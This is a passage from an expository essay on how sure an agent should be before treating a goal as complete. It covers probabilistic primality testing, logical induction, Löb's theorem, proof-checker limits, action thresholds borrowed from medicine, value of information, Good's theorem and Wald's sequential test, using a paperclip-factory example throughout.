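Computers often settle mathematical questions with methods that have a known chance of error. One such method is the Miller–Rabin test, which cryptographers use to find large primes. To test an odd number n, the computer halves n − 1 until it reaches an odd number d. It then picks a random base a, finds the remainder when a^d is divided by n, and squares that remainder repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or n − 1 appears within a fixed number of squarings. If neither happens, n is certainly not prime.

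For example, 221 is 13 × 17. Halving 220 twice gives 55, so the computer raises the base to the 55th power and finds the remainder after dividing by 221. It then squares that remainder once and divides by 221 again to get a second remainder. With 137 as the base, the remainders are 188 and 205, which prove that 221 is composite. With 174, they are 47 and 220, so 221 passes. It passes with only 6 of the 220 possible bases.

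No odd composite number passes for more than a quarter of the bases. The chance that a composite passes 40 rounds with independently chosen bases is therefore at most 4^−40, or about 8 in 10^25. But this is the probability of the passes if the number is composite. The probability that the number is composite given the passes also depends on where it came from. About one in 355 odd numbers with 1,024 binary digits is prime, so a randomly chosen one starts with odds of about 354:1 in favour of being composite. After 40 passes, the probability that it is composite is at most about 3 in 10^22, some 350 times higher than the first figure. If the number came from someone who only ever supplies composites, the probability would still be 1. (Most large composites pass far less often than a quarter of the time, so for random numbers the true figure is much lower than this limit.)

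These figures assume that the computer carries out the test correctly. Some processors occasionally give wrong results without warning. Google engineers reported in 2021 finding a few such faulty cores in every several thousand machines. A 2023 study of more than a million processors at Alibaba found such faults in about 3.6 of every 10,000.

Those rates are per processor, so they can't be compared directly with an error rate per test. Suppose, for illustration, that a faulty processor has a one-in-a-million chance of reporting "prime" whatever the rounds found. The probability of a fault letting a composite through would then be about 3.6 in 10^10, more than 400 trillion times the limit of 4^−40. After about 16 rounds, a fault would be the larger risk, and further rounds on the same processor would hardly help. As with the stuck paperclip inspector, a different kind of check would help more,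 such as running the test on another processor with different software.

### Setting prices on theorems

The Miller–Rabin test has a proven limit on its error rate, but most mathematical questions have no such test. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a general way to assign probabilities to logical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats a claim's probability as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If the price is 50 cents on some day, anyone can buy or sell shares at that price. Meanwhile, a slow but trusted process adds to a list of proven claims.

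The traders are computer programs that read the prices and decide what to buy and sell each day. Their running time may grow only polynomially with the number of days, a standard requirement for efficiency. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains don't, counting the value of its holdings in every scenario consistent with what has been proven so far.

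For example, suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share daily. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent $5 on shares worth $10. The trader then gains another 50 cents every day and has never risked more than $5. Traders can also profit from inconsistent prices. Suppose "A or B" is provable, but neither A nor B is. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents pays $5 for holdings worth at least $10 in every consistent scenario.

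A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can run one. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing collection of traders with limited budgets into one trader, then searches for prices at which that combined trader can make almost no profit.

It follows that every price eventually settles. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The price approaches $1 if the sentence is provable and $0 if it is refutable. If it is neither, the price settles strictly between the two. Logical inductors can also price sentences well without waiting for a proof. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The market will learn to put a price near $1 on the claim that the output is one of those three, long before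 it could run the program. If the distant digits of pi are hard to predict, it will learn to price the claim that a particular one is a 7 at about 10 cents.

A logical inductor's price for a theorem, which represents its confidence, approaches 1, but there is no general way to calculate when the price will get close to 1 and stay there. Suppose a program could compute, for every provable sentence and every level below 1, such as 0.99, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level. Given any sentence, one could then search for a proof while also checking for a price below one of these levels after the corresponding day. If the sentence is provable, the search will eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price will settle below 1, and the check will eventually find a price that is too low. This would decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is known to be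 impossible for theories that can describe computations.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't practical. It uses resources inefficiently and has no way of selecting which questions to work on. It also doesn't resolve Hume's doubt, because it assumes that the list of proven sentences is correct. If a fault put a false sentence on the list, the market's prices would be wrong too.

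### Why a system can't vouch for all its own proofs

Could a machine avoid such doubts by proving that its own proofs are always right? Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that this won't work. Let S be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic and has rules a computer can check. For any sentence P:

$$\text{If } S \text{ proves } (\text{“}S\text{ proves }P\text{”} \rightarrow P), \text{ then } S \text{ proves } P.$$

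Suppose S could prove that whatever it proves is true. It would then prove that if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, S would prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. A consistent system can therefore prove "if this system proves P, then P" only when it already proves P.

The proof depends on a sentence that refers to itself. Write □X for "S proves X", and assume that S proves □P → P.

1. Gödel's methods provide a sentence L that S can show to be equivalent to □L → P.
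2. If S proves L, it also proves that it does so. It can combine this with what L amounts to and derive P. S can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
3. Together with the assumption □P → P, this gives □L → P.
4. That is equivalent to L, so S has now proved L.
5. S can therefore prove □L, and from □L → P it gets P.

The machine can still accept each proof as it finds it, and the theorem doesn't show that any of its proofs is wrong. A stronger system can prove that everything S proves about arithmetic is true, but if the stronger system is consistent, it can't prove the same about itself. A system's proof of its own reliability would offer little reassurance anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove everything, including that it is reliable.

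A logical inductor can instead trust its theory to a degree. It learns to give a probability close to 1 to the claim that no proof below a given length leads to a contradiction, even as that length increases. But if the theory is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so the probability that the inductor gives to there being no such proof of any length converges to a value below 1.

### What a small proof checker can and can't settle

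A mathematician who wants more assurance can use a proof assistant such as Lean, which is software for writing proofs in a formal language. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks every step against a fixed set of rules. The rest of the software may search for a proof, fill in missing steps or suggest useful theorems. If any of that goes wrong, the kernel should reject the result. As long as the kernel is correct, the user doesn't need to trust the rest of the software or whoever wrote the proof.

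Checking a proof by machine removes most of the slips that worried Hume, because nobody has to stay attentive through thousands of steps. The remaining doubt is about the kernel, the processor that runs it and the consistency of the axioms. Developers of proof assistants have occasionally found and fixed kernel bugs that would have let a false theorem through. Checking the proof again with a kernel written by other people, on different hardware, protects against many such faults. The doubt becomes very small, but it is now partly an empirical doubt about machines, so under Cromwell's rule nobody may reduce it to zero.

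The kernel also can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose the machine has to find pi to ten decimal places and prove its answer correct. Cutting off the remaining digits gives 3.1415926535, while rounding gives 3.1415926536. The machine can prove either answer correct under the matching definition of "to ten decimal places". If the user wanted the other one, the machine has not met the goal condition.

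Such mismatches are easy to miss when a statement is more complicated. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A formal version that omitted "positive" would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and a kernel would accept a correct disproof of it. Lean's conventions can also surprise newcomers. In the natural numbers, it defines both 2 − 3 and division by zero as 0. A formal statement that relies on ordinary subtraction can therefore differ in meaning from the textbook version.

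The same problem arises when a proof is meant to guarantee that a real device will work. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) distinguishes understanding what problem a system is meant to solve from understanding why it can be expected to solve it. It describes an experiment in which an evolutionary search program had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The program instead produced a circuit that used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would not have contained this solution, and a proof about the simulated circuit would not have covered it.

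An author can test a formal definition by proving simple consequences it should have, for example that the number defined as pi lies between 3.14 and 3.15. A failed test reveals a mistake, but passing doesn't show that the definition is right in every other respect. Someone still has to read the statement and compare it with what the user wanted, which no proof checker can do.

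## How sure should an agent be before it treats a goal as complete?

An agent that has some doubt about its senses or its reasoning still has to decide whether to stop working on its goal. If it stops, the goal may be incomplete, and if it continues, it may waste effort on a goal it has already achieved. How sure it should be before it stops depends on how bad each mistake would be.

### The costs of stopping and continuing

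Suppose delivering a bad batch of paperclips would cost the factory 1,000 in refunds and lost orders. The machine can rework a batch before delivering it, which costs 10 and always produces a good batch.

| | Batch is good | Batch is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver now | 0 | 1,000 |
| Rework, then deliver | 10 | 10 |

If the batch is bad, delivering it costs 990 more than reworking it. Call this extra cost of wrongly stopping D. If the batch is good, reworking it costs 10 more than delivering it. Call this extra cost of wrongly continuing N. When the machine has a credence of p that the batch is good, delivery saves N with probability p and loses D with probability 1 − p. Delivery therefore has the lower expected cost when pN is greater than (1 − p)D, which rearranges to

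$$p > \frac{D}{D+N}$$

This fraction is the action threshold. When the agent's credence is above it, treating the goal as complete is the better choice. With D at 990 and N at 10, the threshold is 0.99, or odds of 99:1. The machine starts with a credence of 0.9. Delivery then has an expected cost of 100, while rework costs 10, so the machine should rework the batch. One passed inspection raises its credence to 0.9945 and lowers the expected cost of delivery to about 5.5. The machine should then deliver, even though the batch still has a 1 in 181 chance of being bad.

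Other costs lead to other thresholds.

| Cost of a bad delivery | Cost of rework | Threshold | Better choice after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.5 | Deliver |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | Deliver |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.99 | Deliver |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.99999 | Rework |

No single threshold, such as 95% or 99%, suits all of these cases. The last row requires odds of 99,999:1, but passes from the inspector that might be stuck can't raise the odds above 9,000:1. The machine would have to rework the batch or find a different kind of check.

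The example also assumes that rework fixes every bad batch and never spoils a good one. If rework left one in five bad batches unfixed and spoiled one in a hundred good ones, D would fall to 790, N would rise to 20, and the threshold would drop from 0.99 to about 0.975. An agent whose extra work can cause damage has a reason to stop sooner.

As long as a mistake causes only a finite loss, the formula gives a threshold of exactly 1 only when N is zero. An agent therefore needs certainty only if it would lose nothing by continuing after the goal is complete.

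The minimax rule is much more cautious. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed it for cases in which nobody can justify a prior probability. An agent following it chooses the policy whose worst-case expected cost is lowest. Always reworking the batch costs 10 at worst. If the batch is bad, a policy of delivering after some number of passes has an expected cost slightly above 10, because the batch might get through. A machine following the minimax rule therefore reworks every batch, however many inspections it passes. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objects that someone who follows this rule acts as if nature were a malevolent opponent. He grants that such caution is sometimes wise, but says that we lack an account of when.

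### Treatment thresholds in medicine

Doctors use the same formula to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Pauker and Kassirer published it in 1975, and according to Boyles, Lynen and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, their original example was a patient with abdominal pain who might need an operation for appendicitis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat as

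$$P_t = \frac{1}{1 + B/H}$$

B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. The formula is equivalent to H/(H + B), so H corresponds to D and B to N. If missing a case of appendicitis is 19 times as bad as operating needlessly, the threshold is 1/20. A surgeon should then operate whenever the probability of appendicitis is above 5%, even though most patients just above that threshold don't have it.

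The threshold also depends on the patient's condition. Tuberculous meningitis kills almost everyone who goes untreated, and the available tests often miss it. Boyles and colleagues know of only one attempt to measure doctors' thresholds for treating it, in adults who also had HIV. The thresholds ranged from 51.4% for a very stable patient to 0% for a very unstable one. By the formula, doctors considered needless treatment of the stable patient about as bad as wrongly withholding it, and, if the 0% is taken literally, saw no harm in treating the unstable patient needlessly.

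Doctors often can't put numbers on B and H. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) suggest starting from the probability of disease and working out how B and H would have to compare for treatment to be worthwhile. They describe a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms of infection, who has about a 6% chance of developing symptoms. Antibiotics are worthwhile only if failing to treat her would be at least 0.94/0.06, or about 16, times as bad as treating her needlessly. Nixon and colleagues judge that it wouldn't be, and recommend waiting. A factory manager could use the same method without putting a number on the harm of a bad delivery. After one pass, the manager would rework the batch only if wrongly delivering it would be more than 180 times as bad as needlessly reworking it.

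Few doctors use the original model. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds have often seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors apply. One explanation they offer is that the model leaves out how much a particular patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease.

### Goals with many parts

Small doubts about the parts of a goal add up, as they did for the 32 clips. Imagine a courier who has delivered 100 parcels and has a credence of 0.99 that each one went to the right address. If mistakes are independent, the courier's credence that all 100 went to the right address is 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

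Without independence, the credence for the whole round could be anywhere from 0 to 0.99. It is 0.99 if the parcels can only go wrong together, for example because the courier had the wrong street. It is 0 if exactly one parcel is sure to go wrong and it is equally likely to be any of them. Raising the credence for each parcel to 0.9999 narrows the range to between 0.99 and 0.9999, because the chance of at least one mistake is then at most 100 × 0.0001, or 1%, however the mistakes are related.

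Whether 0.37 is too low depends on how the losses from misdelivered parcels combine. If each lost parcel costs one refund, the courier can apply a threshold to each parcel separately. With a refund of 20 and a cost of 1 to go back and check, 0.99 confidence in each delivery is high enough. The courier should go home expecting about one parcel to be in the wrong place, even though this means the goal of delivering all 100 is probably not complete. But if the parcels contain the parts of a single machine that won't run unless all of them arrive, losing one is as bad as losing all 100, so the courier should apply the threshold to the whole round.

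### Accepting a claim or reporting a probability

Anyone who sets a threshold has to judge how bad each mistake would be. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists can't avoid such judgements either, because part of their job is to accept or reject hypotheses. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be ethically. Rudner would require more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that detonating the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever consciously asked the question.

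Rudner argues that scientists can't avoid accepting hypotheses by reporting how probable a hypothesis is and leaving others to decide whether to accept it. In his view, reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which requires the same kind of judgement.

Jeffrey defends the reply. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a doctor to inoculate a child. If a scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all, the decision will be wrong for one of them. Always using the strictest standard would be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should give both of them the same probability and let each decide what to do. He answers Rudner that it isn't a scientist's job to accept hypotheses about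 probabilities either. He admits that his view has great difficulties. For example, physics books state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

An agent that must eventually stop has to weigh the consequences of stopping, and Jeffrey would agree, because stopping is an action. His example is someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. A person betting on whether the ice will hold can adjust the size of the risk to match the strength of their belief, but a skater can't. The machine likewise has to either deliver the batch or keep it.

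Jeffrey's advice applies better to the message sent with the delivery. If an office and a hospital both use the clips, neither can tell from "done" whether the batch is good enough for its purposes. If the machine instead reports its credence of 0.9945, each can apply its own threshold. Rudner's answer is less of a problem here, since the machine can have a credence and act on it without first accepting a claim about what that credence is. But publishing the figure is also an action, and the more the customers could lose if it is wrong, the more carefully the machine should check it first.

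### Does acting require knowledge or certainty?

Some philosophers think an agent needs more than a favourable balance of expected losses. Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, propose that an agent should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if it knows the claim is true. In one of their examples, a head chef tells an assistant to take a cake out of the oven if it is done. An assistant who takes it out without knowing whether it is done looks incompetent, even if the cake turns out to be ready.

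One objection is that people often act sensibly without knowledge. A driver who thinks a restaurant is probably to the left should turn left if she can't find out more. Hawthorne and Stanley answer that her reason for turning is that the restaurant is probably on the left, which she can know. They use expected utility to determine what she should do. On their view, the machine may deliver the batch after one pass if its reason is that the odds are 180 to 1, not that the batch is good.

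The two approaches can still conflict, because Hawthorne and Stanley prefer a framework in which anything an agent knows has a probability of 1. This preserves the principle that an agent can gain knowledge by deduction from things it knows. Otherwise, the courier could know of each of the 100 parcels that it had arrived, yet have a credence of only 0.37 that they all had. But if everything an agent knows has a probability of 1, an agent that knows its goal is complete should stop, however bad a mistake would be. Hawthorne and Stanley consider someone who knows that they turned off the coffee pot but feels a little anxious about it after leaving the house. They find it far from clear that this person ought to go back and check.

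Beddor argues in *Certainty in Action* that knowledge isn't enough. He borrows the case of Hugo, who gets a jellybean for each correct answer about Roman history and a painful shock for each wrong one. Hugo knows that Caesar was born in 100 BC, but he isn't absolutely sure, so it seems sensible for him not to answer. One could reply that he doesn't really know the answer when so much depends on it, but that reply is harder to make in a second case, where the prize is only a keychain. To win it, you have to pick a true statement from a pair. The first is that Boethius wrote *The Consolation of Philosophy*, and the second is that either 1 = 1 or Boethius wrote it. You know both, but you should pick the second because it can't be false.

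Beddor concludes that an agent may rely on a claim only if the claim is certain by the standards of the agent's context. Someone who reasons that a shop is 99.99% likely to be open is relying only on the claim about probability, not on the claim that the shop is open.

Expected utility gives the same answers in both cases without using the concepts of knowledge or certainty. If a shock is 50 times as bad as a jellybean is good, Hugo should answer only if his credence is above 50/51, or about 0.98. In the keychain case, you should pick whichever statement is more probable. Norms of knowledge and certainty are instead useful for deciding when an agent may leave a doubt out of its reasoning. Leaving it out is safe only if including it wouldn't have changed the agent's choice, as with the machine that treated its display as correct during routine work. Beddor suggests that this condition may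 partly determine what counts as certain in a context. If so, the standard for certainty also depends partly on how bad an error would be.

He also gives a case that shows how an agent can be justified in stopping but not in claiming to have finished. Mindy thinks there is a 1% chance of snow tomorrow, and she is offered a bet that pays $1 million if it snows and loses her a penny if it doesn't. She should take the bet, but not on the grounds that it will snow. Similarly, if a bad delivery costs only 20, a machine with a credence of 0.6 that the batch is good should deliver it, but shouldn't tell the customer that it is good.

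### Can an agent ignore a very small doubt?

If enough is at stake, maximizing expected utility can mean continuing even when success is very unlikely. Jeffrey finds this reasoning in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates defends searching for knowledge without being sure that anyone can find it. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of searching, the search is worthwhile at any probability of success above about 1 in 1,000. With a large enough prize, even a one-in-a-trillion chance would justify continuing, which critics call fanaticism.

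One remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. According to the forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714 as a solution to the St. Petersburg paradox, which concerns a game where someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, although a large prize is very unlikely. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends a version of the proposal, arguing that someone who maximises expected utility in such cases will probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. The machine could treat its batch as good once the probability that the batch is bad falls below, say, one in a million.

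A fixed cut-off doesn't account for the stakes. If the chance that the batch is bad is one in two million and a bad batch would cost 1 billion, delivery has an expected cost of 500. A machine that ignores this risk accepts that expected cost to save 10 on rework. Small risks also accumulate. Over a million such batches, the chance of delivering at least one bad one is about 39%. Pruss (2022) considers this long-run accumulation the biggest objection to ignoring small probabilities. He thinks an agent might avoid the objection by keeping improbable outcomes in the calculation but replacing their extreme values with more moderate ones.

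The result can also depend on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities. If a batch could be bad in 1,000 different ways, each with a probability of 1 in 2 million, each falls below the cut-off, but their combined probability is 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the cut-off. The machine could add them up first, but it would need a rule for which outcomes to combine. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure either leads back to fanatical choices or produces cyclic preferences, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

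An agent that gives a possibility zero probability also ignores it in every decision where it matters. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that such an agent won't take any bet on that possibility. The same flaw would lead a machine with a credence of 1 to risk £1 million for a penny.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* calls the choice of cut-off arbitrary, but argues that rounding very improbable outcomes down to zero is sometimes justified because evidence is rarely precise enough to give them a definite probability. The claim about evidence seems right for the perfect simulation without paperclips, since nobody could show that its probability is one in a million instead of one in a billion. It is less clear that zero is the best replacement, because if a mistake would cost 100 billion, reworking the batch for 10 is the better choice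 at either probability.

### When there is no limit to the stakes

As D grows, the threshold D/(D + N) gets closer to 1. If D were infinite, no credence below 1 would be high enough to justify stopping. But if continuing also carried a tiny chance of an infinite loss, the formula couldn't be used to choose between stopping and continuing, as in the earlier case of infinitely good outcomes.

Finite stakes cause trouble too if they have no upper limit. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every way of evaluating such risks has at least one of three problems. For losses, the argument runs roughly as follows. A 99% chance of losing a million seems worse than a certain loss of 1,000, and a 98% chance of losing a billion seems worse still. Each further step multiplies the probability by about 0.99 and the loss by 1,000. After 2,062 steps, the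 probability is down to one in a billion and the loss has 6,190 digits.

If each step makes things worse, and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, the agent should accept a certain loss of 1,000 to avoid that one-in-a-billion chance. To reject this conclusion, it must either deny that "worse than" carries over or hold that at some step, a loss 1,000 times larger doesn't outweigh a slightly lower probability. An agent with a cut-off does the latter, because a single small drop in probability past the cut-off makes it ignore an enormous loss.

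A limit on how bad any outcome can be is a less abrupt form of the same answer. Beyond the limit, a larger loss counts for no more than a smaller one, which is hard to accept if the losses are human lives. The limit is more natural for a paperclip factory, since its owners can lose only what they have invested. If they have invested 1 million and rework costs 10, the machine never needs a credence above 0.99999 to treat its goal as complete.

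## When is one more check worth its cost?

The action threshold compares delivering a batch with reworking it. The machine can usually also inspect the batch again before deciding. Whether it should do so depends on the inspection's cost and expected savings.

### The value of an inspection

The value of information is how much an observation is expected to improve the decision that follows it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines it as the expected performance of a rational agent that sees a signal, minus the best performance an agent can achieve while ignoring it. By this measure, an observation that couldn't change what the agent does has no value, no matter how much it raises the agent's confidence.

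Suppose, as before, that a bad delivery costs 1,000 and that rework costs 10 and always works. The machine starts with a credence of 0.9 that the batch is good. An inspection passes every good batch and 5% of bad ones, and its errors are independent. Without an inspection, the machine should rework the batch at a cost of 10. With one, it can deliver after a pass and rework after a fail. The chance that the batch is bad and passes is 0.005, which adds 5 to the expected cost. The chance that it fails is 0.095, which adds 0.95 for rework. The total is 5.95, so the inspection is worth 10 − 5.95 = 4.05.

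Once the batch has passed one inspection, the machine would deliver it if no more inspections were possible. A second inspection helps only if the batch is bad and the inspection catches it. The machine then pays 10 for rework instead of losing 1,000. The value of the second inspection is therefore the probability that the batch is bad, multiplied by 0.95 and by 990. The same formula covers later inspections.

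| Inspection | Probability that the batch is bad beforehand | Best choice without it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 10 | Rework | 4.05 |
| Second | 1 in 181 | Deliver | 5.20 |
| Third | 1 in 3,601 | Deliver | 0.26 |
| Fourth | 1 in 72,001 | Deliver | 0.013 |

The second inspection is worth more than the first, even though the batch is by then much more likely to be good. The first could save the machine at most 10 in rework, while the second protects it from losing 1,000.

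If each inspection costs 0.5, the machine should inspect twice and then deliver. Even a perfect inspection would then be worth only about 0.27, so no series of further inspections would be worth its cost. The expected total cost of inspections, rework and losses is 6.45 with at most one inspection, 2.20 with at most two and 2.42 with at most three. If each inspection costs 0.01, the machine should make four. If inspections are free, the machine should never stop inspecting under this model, because every further inspection still has some value.

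When repeated checks can share a fault, a check with independent faults can be worth much more than another of the same kind. If the inspector might be stuck, the batch still has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being bad after three passes, so delivering it has an expected loss of about 0.125. Another look by the same inspector is worth only 0.013, while a look by an equally accurate inspector with independent faults would be worth about 0.118.

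### Good's theorem

In 1967, I. J. Good published a short proof that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility. According to Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, Leonard Savage had already proved a form of the theorem, and Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

Let P(e) be the probability that an observation has the result e, and let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of an act a given that result. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act for every possible result, while an agent that looks first can pick a different act for each. Their expected utilities are

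$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_e P(e)\,EU(a \mid e)$$

$$V_{\text{look}} = \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a \mid e)$$

Let a* be the best act for an agent that chooses now. After any result e, the best act is at least as good as a*, because a* is still available. Averaging over all results, weighted by P(e), gives V_look ≥ V_now. Looking is strictly better if some possible result would make another act better than a*.

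The entries below use the first inspection of the batch as an example. Each is the probability of a result multiplied by the expected cost of the act that follows it, so lower is better.

| Act | If the batch passes | If the batch fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always deliver | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Always rework | 9.05 | 0.95 | 10 |
| Choose the cheaper act for each result | 5 | 0.95 | 5.95 |

The theorem is about expected utility, so a check can still lead to a worse outcome. For example, if a bad batch passes inspection, the machine delivers a batch that it would have reworked without the inspection.

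The agent doesn't have to become certain of anything it observes. Graves extends the result to Jeffrey conditioning in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*. Skyrms goes further and drops almost every assumption about how the agent's beliefs will change, except that the agent must trust the change in advance. For example, if the agent supposes that its credence in a claim will be 0.7 after looking, its present credence in the claim on that supposition must also be 0.7.

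### When free evidence makes things worse

Good's proof assumes that checking something doesn't change it. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks whether he is sure it's dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it earlier. A check like this gives excellent evidence that the goal condition held, but it also makes the condition stop holding.

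The agent must also expect to handle the evidence well. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who believes his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes. The prisoner would do better not to look. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists further requirements, including that probabilities are countably additive and that the agent's acts don't change the probabilities of the states of the world. The theorem also relies on maximizing expected utility. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, point out that some people who dislike variation in their possible winnings would sometimes have to refuse free evidence, and that some decision theories count these people's preferences as rational.

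Ahmed and Salow's main counterexample concerns an agent that can't be sure what it has learned. A clock has no markings and a single hand, which is equally likely to point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. You can learn where the hand is to within one position by glancing at it. If it points at 53, your evidence is that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Before looking, you may buy a bet for 60 cents that pays $1 if the number is odd, and another at the same price that pays $1 if it is even. Each has an expected payout of 50 cents, so you should buy neither.

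Suppose you look while the hand is at 53. Two of the three remaining positions are even, so your credence in "even" rises to about 0.67 and you buy the losing bet. The same thing happens wherever the hand points, because both neighbours of an odd number are even and both neighbours of an even number are odd. You are therefore certain to lose 60 cents if you look, even though looking is free.

You could avoid the loss if you knew that your evidence was exactly "52, 53 or 54", because you get that evidence only when the hand is at 53. But you can't learn this from a glance, because you can't distinguish this situation from one where the hand is at 52 and your evidence is "51, 52 or 53". Good's proof assumes that exactly one of the possible results is true, as with "pass" and "fail". The possible results of the glance overlap, so the proof doesn't apply.

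One objection is that a glance would make you more confident in the middle position than in its neighbours. Ahmed and Salow reply that the problem remains for suitably priced bets as long as each neighbour has a credence above 0.25. Another objection is that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow don't claim to refute this, but argue that a principle that depends on such a disputed claim isn't a platitude.

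Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the Bayesian lore that apparent exceptions to Good's principle just hide a cost of learning. This explains the match example, because testing a match uses it up. It also fits an example in Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, in which reading a plot summary spoils a crime novel. It fits the clock example less well, because looking at the clock does harm only through the bad choice that follows.

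Ahmed and Salow replace Good's principle, which is about learning, with the principle that a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can do so for free. In the clock example, a device that detected whether the number was odd and bought the right bet would make you 40 cents, even if you never learned the answer. Similarly, the machine could connect a reliable gauge to its delivery gate so that the gate opens only for good batches, without needing to form any belief about the reading.

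### Wald's two boundaries

The calculations so far require a prior probability and a measure of how bad each mistake would be. An inspector may have neither, and may only want to keep the rates of both kinds of error low. Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for this purpose during the Second World War, when the US military needed to inspect supplies without wasting them.

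Suppose a noisier inspection passes a good batch 75% of the time and a bad one 25% of the time, independently on each attempt. A pass then multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of a good batch by 3, and a fail divides it by 3. Wald's test starts with a ratio of 1. The inspector accepts the batch once the ratio reaches an upper boundary A, rejects it once the ratio falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise inspects it again. If A is 81 and B is 1/81, the inspector accepts the batch once passes outnumber fails by four and rejects it once fails outnumber passes by four.

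Let α be the probability of accepting a bad batch and β the probability of rejecting a good one. Any sequence of results that ends in acceptance is at least A times as probable with a good batch as with a bad one. Adding up all such sequences gives 1 − β ≥ Aα, and the same reasoning at the lower boundary gives β ≤ B(1 − α). The ratio usually stops close to a boundary, so Wald treated both as equalities:

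$$A \approx \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B \approx \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

In this example the ratio always lands exactly on a boundary, so the formulas are exact, and both error rates are 1/82, or about 1.2%.

This test takes 7.8 inspections on average. An inspector who fixes the number in advance and goes by the majority needs 17 to get an error rate of about 1.2%. TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* gives a typical saving of a factor of two to three. The saving comes from easy cases. About 32% of good batches pass their first four inspections, and the sequential inspector can then stop, while the other inspector still has 13 to do. However, about 5% of sequential runs need more than 17 inspections. In 1948, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whether the batch is good or bad.

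Their proof assumes that every batch is one of the two kinds the test was designed for. If a borderline batch passes half the time, the test takes 16 inspections on average, and almost all the saving disappears.

The boundaries also apply to the likelihood ratio, so an inspector's credence when the ratio reaches a boundary still depends on the prior. A Bayesian who pays a fixed price for each observation should use a rule of the same form, with two credences as its boundaries. The costs of the mistakes and the price of an observation determine those credences.

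### When to stop looking for a weed

Eradication programmes must decide this without a reliable inspection. In *Optimal eradication*, Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006) studied when to stop looking for an invasive plant. They call it fanciful to be sure that the plant has gone, because surveyors miss plants and seeds can survive in the soil. They say managers commonly declare success ad hoc, when they think the seeds must have died, or when the evidence reaches an arbitrary level such as 1% or 5%. They propose instead choosing the number of consecutive surveys without a sighting that minimises expected cost. Each extra survey costs money, but stopping too soon lets a surviving population spread.

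Their model uses estimates of the chance that a survey detects the plant if it is there and the chance that the population persists. A simpler calculation that leaves out persistence and uses invented figures shows why a fixed confidence level is a poor guide. Suppose the plant has a 50% chance of having survived, and each survey has a 60% chance of finding it if it has. Another survey is worthwhile if its chance of finding the plant, multiplied by the damage that finding it would prevent, exceeds the survey's cost.

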